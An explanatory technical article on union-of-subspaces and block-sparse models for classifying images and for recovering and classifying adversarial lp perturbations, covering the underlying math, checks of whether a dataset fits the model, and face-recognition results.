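# Union-of-subspaces models for classifying signals and detecting adversarial attacks

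## What a union of subspaces is and how it is used against attacks

A union of subspaces is a geometric model of data. It assumes that every data point lies in one of several flat, low-dimensional pieces of a much larger space. Each class usually has its own piece, so a collection of face photographs would have one for each person. Engineers first used the model to reconstruct signals from measurements, and later to classify them. In 2022 researchers applied it to adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They gave the attacks flat pieces of their own, then worked out which clean signal and which attack add up to the input.

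### Vectors, subspaces and unions

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Stacking a digital image's columns of pixels into one long column turns the image into a vector. *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization* (Wright and Ma, 2008) treats face photographs this way. Each photograph in its main example is a list of 8,064 numbers, or one point in a space of 8,064 dimensions. Adding two images means adding them pixel by pixel, and multiplying an image by a number brightens or darkens it.

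A linear subspace is a set of vectors that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each member. Multiplying a member by zero gives the origin, so every subspace contains the origin. In three dimensions, the subspaces are the origin alone, the lines and planes through it, and the whole space. A line has dimension one and a plane has dimension two.

*Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)* (2012) gives the example of a vertical line (all points whose first two coordinates are zero) and a horizontal plane (all points whose third coordinate is zero), arranged like a pole through a floor. We can add a second line that passes through the same point on the plane in the direction (1, 1, 1). The union of these three subspaces is the set of all points on either line or on the plane. Nearly all of the surrounding space is outside it.

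The union is not itself a subspace. The point (0, 0, 1) is on the pole and (1, 0, 0) is on the floor, but their sum, (1, 0, 1), is on neither, nor is it on the slanted line. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Eldar and Mishali, 2008) makes the same point about a union of lines, which contains the multiples of each line's direction but not the combinations of different directions. Excluding these combinations makes the model informative. The smallest single subspace that holds both lines and the floor is all of three-dimensional space, which excludes no points. The drawback of the union is an extra unknown, the subspace a given point came from, which is what classification tries to determine.

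The subspaces in the picture are disjoint, meaning that any two of them meet only at the origin. If two classes shared a line, a point on that line would belong equally to both. But even disjoint subspaces are close together near the origin. *Consistent line clustering using geometric hypergraphs* (2025) studies noisy points from two crossing lines and observes that points near the crossing carry little information about which line produced them.

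### Dictionaries, atoms and blocks

A dictionary is a matrix whose columns, called atoms, combine in a weighted sum to rebuild a signal. Each atom's weight is called its coefficient. In classification, the atoms are usually the training examples, and a block is the group of atoms from one class.

The picture above needs only four atoms, each of length one: one along the pole, one along the slanted line and two at right angles on the floor. They form three blocks, one for each subspace. The point (2, 2, 2) is on the slanted line and equals 2√3 (about 3.46) times the slanted atom. It is also the sum of (0, 0, 2) from the pole and (2, 2, 0) from the floor, and any weighted average of these two representations gives the same point. With four unknown coefficients and only three equations, there are infinitely many solutions. Most of them don't show which subspace contains the point, but the solution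 that uses only one block does. Block-sparse recovery is the search for a representation that uses as few blocks as possible.

Ordinary sparse recovery counts single atoms instead of blocks, and the two counts can differ widely. Eldar and Mishali's statement that any block-sparse vector is also sparse holds when the blocks are about equal in length, but *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2011) gives a counterexample with 298 coefficients in 100 blocks. Only 2 of the blocks (2%) are active, but they contain 200 of the coefficients (67%). These numbers work if the two active blocks have 100 atoms each and the other 98 have one each. Conversely, in a dictionary of 40 blocks with 100 atoms each, a vector with one nonzero coefficient per block uses only 1% of the atoms but all of the blocks.

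For classification, counting blocks is more natural. Images of one face in a fixed pose under changing light lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace, and a block often holds more than nine training images. Reconstructing a new photograph may well take a large share of them, but that doesn't make the representation worse as long as they all show the same person.

### Norms

A norm is a measure of a vector's size. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, write the general lq norm as the sum of the absolute entries, each raised to the power q, with the q-th root taken at the end. The cases that matter here are these, with the vector (3, −4, 0, 2) as an example:

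- The **l1 norm** adds up the absolute values, which gives 9.
- The **l2 norm** is ordinary Euclidean length, about 5.39.
- The **l-infinity norm** is the largest absolute value, 4.
- The **l0 "norm"** counts the nonzero entries, 3. It is not a true norm, since doubling the vector leaves it unchanged.
- The **block norm**, or l1/l2 norm, takes the Euclidean length of each block and adds the lengths. If the first two entries form one block and the others stand alone, it is 5 + 0 + 2 = 7.

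Ideally, one would minimise the number of active blocks, but that problem is NP-hard. In general, it means trying every small selection of blocks and checking whether it can produce the signal. The block norm is a convex substitute for the count. Every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum, so a search can't get stuck at a worse solution, and standard software solves the problem efficiently.

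The choice of norm changes the answer a great deal. In a small demonstration, Elhamifar and Vidal placed ten points in each of three subspaces of three-dimensional space and rebuilt one point from the others. The solution became sparser as they went from l-infinity to l2 to l1, and the l1 solution used just two points, both from the correct subspace. The same thing happens with the point (2, 2, 2) and the four atoms above:

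| Norm to minimise | Slanted line | Pole | Floor (two atoms) | Active blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 or block norm | 3.46 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| l2 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| l-infinity | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 and 1.27 | 3 |

Every row reconstructs the point exactly, but only the first shows which subspace it is in. The stand-in can disagree with the true count, for example when the atoms of the correct class are all bunched together in one part of their subspace. The recovery theorems specify how much bunching is tolerable.

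### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack adds a perturbation to an input to cause a wrong prediction. Attacks on a trained model's inputs are usually called evasion attacks, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists them among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning. If x is the clean input and δ the perturbation, the classifier receives x′ = x + δ. An lp attack keeps δ small by capping its l1, l2 or l-infinity norm.

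The three caps allow quite different changes. In *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) set them at 0.3 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.3 just meets the l-infinity cap, but gives an l2 norm of 8.4 and an l1 norm of about 235, far over the other two caps. Turning a single pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three norms, so the l1 and l2 caps permit it and the l-infinity cap does not. Such differences may make it possible to tell afterwards which norm an attacker used. The changes are small, but attacks within the l-infinity cap cut an undefended network's accuracy from 99% on clean digits to almost zero.

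Thaker and colleagues built their attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker needs the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and its gradient, which gives the direction of change in the pixels that raises the loss fastest. PGD repeatedly takes a step in a direction based on the gradient. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the result back to the nearest permitted point, which is called projection. (The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) In the l-infinity version that *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes, each step shifts every pixel by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and the projection trims any change that is too large. The attacker can also start from a random point inside the permitted region, as *Predicting Adversarial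 Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes.

Madry and colleagues, who made PGD a standard test, ran it from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at similar peaks of the loss. They therefore argued that PGD is the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. Their argument concerns attacks on the network itself. A harder test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of a defence and targets the whole system.

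### One equation and three questions

Recovering x and δ from x′ alone looks hopeless at first, because many different pairs add up to the same input. Thaker and colleagues get around this by assuming structure on both sides. They suppose that the clean signal is a combination of training examples from its own class. They also suppose that the perturbation is a combination of known perturbations, which they make beforehand by attacking the training examples. The first set of examples fills a signal dictionary Dₛ and the second an attack dictionary Dₐ, so that

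**x′ = Dₛcₛ + Dₐcₐ**

The attacked input equals the signal dictionary Dₛ times block-sparse coefficients cₛ, plus the attack dictionary Dₐ times block-sparse coefficients cₐ. Dₛ has one block per class. Dₐ has one block for each pairing of a class with an attack type, so ten digits and attacks under three norms give 30 attack blocks. Thaker and colleagues used 200 atoms per block, so the digit problem has 8,000 unknown coefficients and 784 equations. The equations alone can't determine the coefficients, so the method relies on block sparsity to narrow the solutions. Ideally, only one block of cₛ and one block of cₐ are nonzero, in which case Dₛcₛ is the clean image and Dₐcₐ is the perturbation.

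Real data may not obey these assumptions. Thaker and colleagues themselves say that the images of one digit do not form a linear subspace.

The solution can be used for three tasks that are easily confused. The first is deciding which class the input belongs to, and the active block of cₛ is the evidence for that. The second, attack-type classification, is deciding which norm the attacker used, given that there was an attack, and it depends on the active block of cₐ. The third, attack detection, is deciding whether anyone attacked the input at all.

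The 2022 paper calls its classifier the structured block-sparse classifier (SBSC). Its "structured block-sparse attack detector" (SBSAD) is confusingly named, because it classifies the type of attack. It picks whichever of the three attack types leaves the smallest reconstruction error, and "no attack" is not an option, so it would assign an attack type even to a clean image. Thaker and colleagues do say in their review of earlier work that detection is a fundamentally different task from theirs. Anyone who wants detection has to add a further test.

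### Where the model came from

The model comes from sampling theory, the study of when a set of measurements is enough to reconstruct a signal. Classical results often assumed that the signal lies in one known subspace. Earlier work on unions had established when reconstruction is possible and stable, but gave no practical algorithm. Eldar and Mishali provided one in 2008 by showing that recovery from a structured union is a block-sparse recovery problem, which minimising the block norm solves under suitable conditions. *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation* (Wright, Yang and colleagues, 2009) applied a related idea to faces, identifying each one by looking for a sparse combination of training images that rebuilds it. To handle sunglasses and other damage, it added an error term equivalent to a second dictionary with one atom for each pixel. *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition*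 (Wright, Ganesh and colleagues, 2011) stressed that this works only when the damage is limited to a fraction of the pixels. Also in 2011, Elhamifar and Vidal recast the face problem as one of counting whole blocks, and extended the theory to blocks with more images than their subspace has dimensions. A perturbation with a capped l2 or l-infinity norm can change every pixel, which makes the single-pixel dictionary a poor fit, so Thaker and colleagues replaced it with a dictionary of attacks.

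## Checking whether a dataset fits the model

The checks for fit test whether each class lies near a low-dimensional subspace and whether the subspaces of different classes are far enough apart to separate the classes. They need only clean, labelled training data and ordinary linear algebra, so it makes sense to run them before building any attack dictionary.

### Singular values, held-out error and angles

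The training images of one class form the columns of a matrix. The singular value decomposition of this matrix finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the data's squared length lies along each one, and the singular values are the square roots of those amounts. If the class lies exactly in a d-dimensional subspace, at most d singular values are positive and the rest are zero. With a little noise, the rest are small, and a plot of the values in decreasing order has a knee after the d-th. If the curve slopes down with no knee, no particular d suits the class.

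Elhamifar and Vidal plotted these curves in 2012 for two datasets. The Hopkins 155 set has 155 videos of moving objects. Each point tracked on an object gives one long vector of its coordinates across the frames. Under a simplified camera model, the vectors from one rigid object lie in a linear subspace of dimension at most four, and the measured singular values do fall almost to zero after the fourth. The Extended Yale B set has 64 frontal photographs of each of 38 people under different lights. Its curves bend near the ninth singular value and then decay gradually, so a nine-dimensional subspace approximates one person's photographs fairly well but not exactly.

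Subtracting the average first can change where the drop occurs. When Elhamifar and Vidal did so for the motion data, the drop moved from four to three, because the points lie on a three-dimensional affine subspace that doesn't pass through the origin. The dictionary model uses subspaces through the origin, so the average should not be subtracted.

Singular values alone can make a class look lower-dimensional than it is when the training set is small, because twenty images span at most twenty dimensions however complicated the class is. One can avoid this problem by setting some images aside, fitting a d-dimensional subspace to the others, and projecting each held-out image onto it. The length of the residual (the image minus its projection), divided by the length of the image, is 0 if the subspace reconstructs the image perfectly and 1 if it captures none of it. Projecting the same images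 onto the other classes' subspaces gives the other residuals that the residual rule compares.

| Error on own class | Error on other classes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The model fits |
| Low | Low | The subspaces overlap, or are so large that they hold almost any image |
| High | Higher still | The subspaces describe the data badly, but the residual rule may still rank the classes correctly |
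| High | The same or lower | The residual rule will fail |

A high error on the image's own class can mean that the class is curved or that the training set is too small. Adding training images helps to tell which. If the error then falls while d stays fixed, the set was too small. If it falls only when d also rises, the class needs many dimensions.

The last check is the angles between subspaces, which subspace coherence measures. Elhamifar and Vidal give a quick way to compute it as the largest singular value of AᵢᵀAⱼ, where the columns of each matrix are perpendicular unit vectors that span one of the two subspaces. For the pole, the slanted line and the floor of the earlier picture, this gives 0 between pole and floor (90 degrees), 0.58 between pole and slanted line (55 degrees) and 0.82 between slanted line and floor (35 degrees). A value of 1 means that two subspaces share a line, which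 is unavoidable if their dimensions add up to more than the number of pixels, as with two 400-dimensional classes of 784-pixel images.

Points can be sorted into their subspaces even when the angles between the subspaces are fairly small. The subspaces are 10 to 20 degrees apart in Extended Yale B, a set of face photographs, and less than 10 degrees apart in Hopkins 155, a set of motion data. Elhamifar and Vidal sorted the unlabelled points of both sets. Their method misplaced 2.2% of the motion points on average. With ten people's faces it misplaced 10.9%, but this fell to 0.9% after they cleaned each person's photographs with robust principal component analysis, which splits a set of images into a low-dimensional part and errors in a few pixels. The angles were evidently wide enough, and most of the errors on faces came from photographs that departed from their subspaces.

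They also counted how often a point's nearest neighbours belong to another subspace. This almost never happened in the motion data but was common among the faces. Even after the cleaning, a method that relies on neighbours assigned 35% of the ten people's photographs to the wrong person. A dataset can therefore fit a union of subspaces well even if nearest-neighbour methods perform badly on it.

### Why faces under changing light fit

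If the face and the camera stay still and the camera records values proportional to brightness, a photograph taken under two lamps is the sum of the photographs taken under each lamp alone. The images of one face under all possible lighting therefore span a linear subspace, and its dimension is surprisingly small. In 2003, Basri and Jacobs derived a figure of nine dimensions for matte (Lambertian) surfaces, which look equally bright from every direction. The brightness of a matte patch depends only on its reflectance and the light that reaches it. For a distant lamp, that light is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the lamp and the direction the patch faces, and it is zero if the patch faces away.

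Under more complicated lighting, the shading of each patch is the sum of the light from the half of the surroundings it faces, weighted by this cosine. The weighted sum blurs the lighting, so fine detail in it has almost no effect on the shading. This effect can be measured with spherical harmonics, which are patterns on a sphere that are like sine waves of rising frequency: one constant pattern, three that vary slowly, five that vary a little faster, and so on. The cosine weighting, with its cut-off at zero, has 37.5% of its squared size in the constant pattern, 50% in the next three and 11.7% in the next five, so these nine patterns account for more than 99% of it. Each pattern corresponds to one image of the face, and any photograph of the face is close to a weighted sum of these nine images.

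The cut-off at zero accounts for attached shadows, where the skin faces away from the lamp, but not for cast shadows, such as the shadow of the nose on a cheek. Photographs with cast shadows still add up, but the sharp edge of a cast shadow moves with the lamp, and a moving edge takes many dimensions to describe. Shiny highlights also move with the lamp. Elhamifar and Vidal treat both as errors limited to a few pixels, and the effect of their cleaning step supports this treatment.

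Misalignment and pose changes worsen the fit more, because they move every feature of the face at once. *Self-Supervised Convolutional Subspace Clustering Network* (2019) points out that face photographs in practice are often misaligned and vary in pose and expression, so one person's images no longer lie in a linear subspace. The nine-dimensional result is about cropped, frontal photographs taken in a laboratory. Thaker and colleagues chose Extended Yale B because it fits their assumptions, and acknowledge that research on adversarial attacks doesn't usually use it.

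### A bright dot on a ring

A toy example shows why the model fits data with movement so poorly. Each image has five pixels arranged in a ring. Class A consists of the images with one bright pixel, e₁ to e₅. Class B consists of those with two adjacent bright pixels, b₁ = e₁ + e₂, b₂ = e₂ + e₃, and so on round to b₅ = e₅ + e₁.

Only the position of the dot varies within class A, but its five images are perpendicular to one another and span all five dimensions. Their singular values are all 1, so there is no knee. Class B also spans the whole space, with singular values of 2, 1.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.62. The two subspaces are therefore identical, and their coherence is 1.

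Now suppose that e₁ is missing from A's training set and turns up as a test image. The other four images of A are all dark at position 1, so no combination of them helps, and the error on A is 100%. The five images of B rebuild e₁ exactly, as half their alternating sum:

**e₁ = ½(b₁ − b₂ + b₃ − b₄ + b₅)**

Pixel 1 appears twice with a plus sign, while every other pixel appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out. The error on B is zero, so the residual rule classifies the input as B with the highest possible confidence.

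Subtracting one image from another is physically odd, but forbidding negative coefficients doesn't correct the answer. The best non-negative combination is a third of b₁ plus a third of b₅, and its 58% error is still lower than A's 100%. A complete training set doesn't fully solve the problem either. Both classes then rebuild every image exactly with a single block, so neither the residual nor the number of blocks can separate them. The size of the coefficients favours A for a one-pixel image (1 against 1.58, with atoms of length one), but the classes tie for a two-pixel image.

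The held-out test would have revealed the problem. If any image of A is left out, the rest of A rebuilds it with an error of 100%. For B, the error is 63%. Yet the complete other class rebuilds the left-out image perfectly in both cases. The problem is worse for larger images. Images of a single bright pixel that can be anywhere in a 28 by 28 grid have two degrees of freedom but span 784 dimensions.

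Real objects are smoother than a single pixel, so a slightly shifted copy of an image is close to the original plus a small multiple of a fixed "difference" image, which is a linear change. This approximation fails for larger shifts. That may explain why Elhamifar and Vidal listed handwritten digits with varying rotation, position and thickness among the data that lie in low-dimensional subspaces, while Vidal's later paper with Thaker and Giampouras denies that the full set of images of a digit does. Photographs of objects vary even more. *Unsupervised Manifold Linearizing and Clustering* (2023) warns that many real datasets may not lie near a union of linear subspaces, and uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as a test case.

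### Low intrinsic dimension is not low linear dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of variables needed to locate a point in it. Its linear dimension is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains it. The surface of a globe centred on the origin has intrinsic dimension two and linear dimension three. The images of a dot sliding around the five-pixel ring have intrinsic dimension one and linear dimension five. Mathematicians call a set like the globe's surface a manifold because any small enough piece of it looks flat. Researchers have found that many image sets have low intrinsic dimension, but this doesn't establish that a subspace model fits them.

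The best-known measurements are those of Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their method uses the distances from each image to its k nearest neighbours. In a d-dimensional set, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2 to the power d, so in high dimensions the successive neighbours are at nearly the same distance. With Tⱼ as the distance to the j-th neighbour, the estimate at one point is

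**d ≈ 1 / (the average of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, k − 1)**

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the estimate is about 7.4. For a whole dataset, Pope and colleagues average the logarithms over all points before inverting.

With k = 3, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of 7 for MNIST, 13 for CIFAR-10 and 26 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image. With k = 20, the estimates rose to 13, 26 and 43. The ranking of the datasets hardly depends on k, but the values are uncertain by a factor of nearly two. As a check, the researchers made dog pictures with an image generator that had only ten freely varying inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

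The method is less dependable in higher dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested it and a closely related method on manifolds of known dimension. Both underestimated the true dimension, by a margin that grew drastically as the dimension rose. They mainly question the use of such estimates inside neural networks, where they prove that the true dimension cannot increase from layer to layer, although the estimates do. For raw images, the published numbers are best read as probable lower bounds.

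Curvature can make the number of linear directions needed to describe data much larger than its number of degrees of freedom. Local principal component analysis counts the linear directions needed in a small neighbourhood. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied it to 698 pictures of a sculpted face that vary in three ways, two for the camera and one for the light. The neighbour-distance method gave 4.3 and local principal component analysis gave 10. For MNIST images of the digit 1, the figures were 9.0 and 15.4. *Estimating Dataset Dimension via Singular Metrics under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) tested local principal component analysis on images with a known dimension of 12 and got 29. Even small neighbourhoods seem to need two or three times as many linear directions as there are degrees of freedom, and a whole class could need far more.

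### Evidence for separate manifolds

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, tested a curved counterpart of the union of subspaces, in which the classes occupy separate manifolds of different dimensions. One of their tests uses the fact that common image generators turn random numbers into images by a continuous function, which cannot turn one connected set into several disconnected ones. If the classes are disconnected, a single generator has to produce some images that fall in the gaps between them, so a separate generator for each class should do better. Brown and colleagues gave both arrangements the same amount of computation and scored the images by FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones. To rule out the extra parameters as the cause of any improvement, they also trained separate generators on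 random groups of images.

| Dataset (lower FID is better) | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Three datasets behave as predicted. The SVHN scores varied so much between runs that their differences mean little, although a second type of generator did perform better with the split by class. On CIFAR-100 the split made results much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images in each class. They call disconnected classes the simplest explanation for the gains elsewhere, but a single class is probably easier to model than ten together even if the classes touch, which could also explain the gains.

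Their other test estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and much more than between random samples of one class.

These results support one piece per class, but they don't show whether the pieces are flat. Strictly speaking, disconnected classes contradict a union of linear subspaces, which is always connected because every subspace contains the origin. In practice the contradiction is mild, since real images fill only part of any subspace and lie away from the origin, which is the all-black image.

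More recent work hasn't closed the gap. *3L-D* (2026) introduces a set of video frames at six light levels. It found a low intrinsic dimension for the clean frames, lower than for standard image sets, as would be expected when each frame closely resembles the one before it. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) gives theorems on when data could be used to certify that they lie near a manifold. Its MNIST experiment does not test those theorems, and in a simulation with points on a sphere, all 200 of its finite-sample error bounds were too loose to exclude anything.

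### Joining flat patches of a curved class

Thaker and colleagues answer the objection that images of digits lie on a curved set by arguing that a dictionary with a sparsity constraint is not really a linear model, because different inputs use different atoms. Manifold learning often approximates a curved set near each point by the flat piece through that point's nearest neighbours, and they say block sparsity joins such pieces together. They give this as their reason for trying MNIST, where the model does perform well.

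The argument works if each block is a small patch of the manifold. But their dictionary has one block for each digit, and they say that the coefficients need not be sparse within a block. A block of 200 images can therefore produce any combination of the 200, including combinations of images that look nothing alike. The penalty on large coefficients somewhat favours images that resemble the input, but it doesn't exclude the rest. Using small patches would require several blocks per class or a rule that admits only near neighbours, and in Extended Yale B near neighbours can belong to the wrong class.

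Flat patches also require dense data. If a surface bends with radius R, a flat patch of radius r misses it by about r²/2R at the edge. Halving that error means shrinking the patches by a factor of √2, which multiplies their number by 2 to the power d/2 for a d-dimensional surface. With Pope and colleagues' k = 10 estimates of d, that is 64 times as many patches for MNIST (d = 12) and about 5,800 times as many for CIFAR-10 (d = 25). Each patch also needs at least d + 1 images to span it. Pope and colleagues illustrate the same exponential growth with a cube, where sampling the corners alone takes 2 to the power d points. That is 4,096 points for d = 12 and 512 for d = 9, roughly the estimated dimension of the digit 1 alone. By comparison, Thaker and colleagues used 200 atoms for each digit. Real images are not spread evenly over a cube, so these counts are rough guides, but 200 atoms can hardly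 tile a digit with small flat patches.

Patches would do harm in the ring. The average of e₁ and e₂ is half of b₁, so filling the gap between these two neighbouring images of class A produces an image of class B.

The good results on digits have another possible explanation. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Representation Classification Beyond ℓ1 Minimization and the Subspace Assumption*, argue that this kind of classifier needs neither an exact reconstruction nor a perfect choice of atoms, as long as the correct class dominates the representation, so that its part of the reconstruction is closer to the input than any other class's part. A digit's 200 training images could dominate in this way without forming a subspace or a set of patches, which is the third case in the table of held-out errors. Shen and colleagues prove only that the error rate of one version of the classifier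 goes to zero as the training set grows, and their proof still assumes that each class has a subspace and that no class's subspace lies within the combined span of the others. The ring violates the last condition because the images of B span everything in A.

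## Classifying a signal with one dictionary

Sparse-representation classification, which Wright and colleagues applied to faces in 2009, rebuilds a signal from the training examples of all classes at once, then checks how closely each class's contribution matches the signal. It has no learning phase and solves a new optimisation problem for each signal.

### The procedure

1. Write each training example as a column and group the columns by class. This gives a dictionary D = [D₁ D₂ … Dₙ] with one block per class.
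2. Divide each column by its Euclidean length, so that every atom has length one.
3. If the signals are large, reduce their dimension by applying the same linear map to the atoms and to the new signal y.
4. Among all coefficient vectors c for which Dc lies within a small distance δ of y, find the one with the smallest norm.
5. For each class i, keep only that class's coefficients cᵢ and compute the residual ‖y − Dᵢcᵢ‖₂. Choose the class with the smallest residual.

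Without the division by length, a photograph twice as bright as another would need only half the coefficient, so minimising the coefficients would favour bright training images. But the division also discards the lengths, which can matter for classification. Shen and colleagues give the example of classes that all lie on one line through the origin. These classes coincide once every example has length one, so the method can't tell them apart.

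Reducing the dimension saves time, but it can also leave fewer equations than unknowns. The photographs in Extended Yale B have 32,256 pixels each. Elhamifar and Vidal reduced each one to 132 numbers by shrinking the picture, by multiplying it by a random matrix, or by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training images vary most. With 32 training images of each of 38 people, there are 1,216 unknown coefficients. At full resolution there are far more equations than unknowns, and normally a single best fit. With 132 equations there are infinitely many exact fits, and the choice of norm determines which one is selected.

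### A worked example

Suppose class A has the atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), class B has the single atom (1, 1, 1)/√3, and the signal is (1, 1, 0.1), which is just above A's plane. Only B's atom has a nonzero third coordinate, so its coefficient must be 0.1 × √3, or about 0.17, and B contributes (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A contributes the remaining (0.9, 0.9, 0). This is the only exact solution, so minimizing any norm of the coefficients gives the same result.

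Both blocks are active, so counting active blocks doesn't determine the class. We compare the residuals instead. A's share alone differs from the signal by (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), an error of 0.17, and B's share alone differs by (0.9, 0.9, 0), an error of 1.27. A has the smaller error, so we assign the signal to class A.

These residuals use the coefficients from the joint solution. The older nearest-subspace method fits each class separately, which here gives errors of 0.10 for A and 0.73 for B. Both errors are smaller, but their ratio is the same.

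### Three norms to minimise

Wright and colleagues minimised the plain l1 norm. Elhamifar and Vidal compared it with two norms that group the coefficients by block. The coefficient block norm, introduced earlier, sums the lengths ‖cᵢ‖₂. The reconstruction block norm sums ‖Dᵢcᵢ‖₂, the length of the vector that each block contributes to the signal.

In the example, the choice of norm matters once the fit need not be exact. If we allow an error of 0.33, both block norms drop B and use 0.78 of each of A's atoms. Plain l1 instead raises B's coefficient from 0.17 to 0.28, because B's atom points closer to the signal than either of A's atoms does by itself and the l1 norm penalizes A's two atoms separately. The residual rule still picks A, but by a much narrower margin, with errors of 0.56 for A and 1.19 for B.

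The two block norms agree here because A's atoms are perpendicular and have length one. They come apart when a block is redundant, meaning that it has more atoms than its subspace has dimensions, as with 32 photographs of a face that lie near a nine-dimensional subspace. Adding the atom (1, 1, 0)/√2 to class A makes it redundant without changing its plane. The cheapest way for A to produce its share (0.9, 0.9, 0) then costs:

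| Norm | A with two atoms | A with three atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain l1 | 1.80 | 1.27 |
| Coefficient block norm | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| Reconstruction block norm | 1.27 | 1.27 |

The coefficient block norm therefore penalizes a class less when it has more training examples in the right direction. The reconstruction block norm does not depend on how many such examples there are. It also does not penalize coefficients that make the atoms sum to the zero vector, such as 1, 1 and −√2 on A's three atoms. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore suggest setting a block's coefficients to zero when its contribution is negligible and, in practice, adding a small penalty on the coefficients.

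If the atoms of every block are linearly independent, a block has nonzero coefficients exactly when it makes a nonzero contribution, so both ways of counting active blocks give the same number. The two convex norms can still differ greatly. For example, two photographs of one face can easily give atoms of length one that are 10 degrees apart. A vector of length one in the direction of their difference contributes 8.1 to the coefficient block norm and 1 to the reconstruction block norm.

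The reconstruction block norm depends only on the subspace that a block spans, so it cannot distinguish two classes that span the same space. In the five-pixel ring, plain l1 and the coefficient block norm favoured the right class for an image with one bright pixel, but the reconstruction block norm would give a tie.

### Occluded pixels

To allow for sunglasses and other damage to some of the pixels, the model becomes y = Dc + e, and the l1 norm of the error vector e is added to the quantity to minimise. This amounts to appending to D an identity matrix, whose columns are the single-pixel atoms mentioned earlier. The residual rule then also subtracts the estimated error, comparing ‖y − Dᵢcᵢ − e‖₂ across the classes.

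A small example shows why this works. Suppose the dictionary contains one flat grey patch of five equal pixels, and the image is (2, 2, 2, 9, 2), with something bright over the fourth pixel. Minimising the absolute errors gives the patch a brightness of 2 and assigns the surplus of 7 to the fourth pixel. Least squares gives a brightness of 3.4, which is wrong at every pixel. The l1 fit stays at 2 because raising the brightness would add more error at the four clean pixels than it would remove at the damaged one.

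Adding 0.1 to every pixel of a clean patch raises the best-fit brightness to 2.1, with no error. The training image's coefficient absorbs the whole perturbation, and the identity matrix represents none of it. This happens because no clean pixels remain to keep the coefficient at its true value.

Shi, Eriksson and colleagues (2011) objected in *Is face recognition really a compressive sensing problem?* that an identity matrix can represent any image without using the face photographs. It can, but the coefficients then have a large l1 norm. A change of equal size to each of k pixels has an l1 norm √k times its Euclidean length. Representing an image spread evenly over 8,064 pixels with the identity matrix therefore takes an l1 norm about 90 times the image's length, whereas a good matching photograph takes one about equal to that length.

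The same arithmetic makes the identity matrix a poor tool against attacks. To represent an equal shift of all 784 pixels of a digit, it needs coefficients whose absolute values sum to 28 times the shift's Euclidean length. Training images can reproduce parts of the shift with a much smaller sum, so those parts end up in the class coefficients. An attacker also has a strong incentive to choose a perturbation that resembles another class.

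Small dense noise does much less harm if it is random, because the tolerance δ allows for it. *Approximate Subspace-Sparse Recovery with Corrupted Data via Constrained ℓ1-Minimization* (Elhamifar, Soltanolkotabi and Sastry, 2014) studies Gaussian noise of length up to ε in both the signal and the atoms. It proves that if the subspaces are far enough apart and well covered by atoms, the atoms of the signal's own class reconstruct it with an error proportional to ε, and the coefficients on all other classes add up to at most a multiple of ε. An attack, by contrast, can put its whole length into the one direction that best confuses two classes, which random noise almost never does.

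Shi and colleagues proposed to replace the identity matrix with 152 pictures of grey boxes in various positions, and the l1 norm with least squares. Wright and colleagues tested this alternative in their 2011 reply, along with least squares without an error term. They tested artificial damage on Extended Yale B and real disguises on AR, another set of face photographs.

| Damage | l1 with identity matrix | Least squares | Least squares with boxes |
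|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pixels, at random | 100% | 83.4% | 81.2% |
| 70% of pixels, at random | 90.7% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| 80% of pixels, at random | 37.5% | 15.9% | 15.2% |
| One block, 30% of the image | 98.5% | 87.4% | 92.7% |
| One block, 50% of the image | 65.3% | 60.9% | 66.2% |
| Sunglasses | 87% | 59.5% | 83% |
| Scarf | 59.5% | 85% | 82.5% |

The l1 method tolerates a lot of scattered damage but much less damage in one contiguous block. A scarf covers over 40% of the face, which is more than the method can tolerate, and even plain least squares does better there. Wright and colleagues point to an extension that uses the fact that covered pixels are adjacent. It recognised at least 97% of the faces with either disguise.

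### Experiments on undamaged signals

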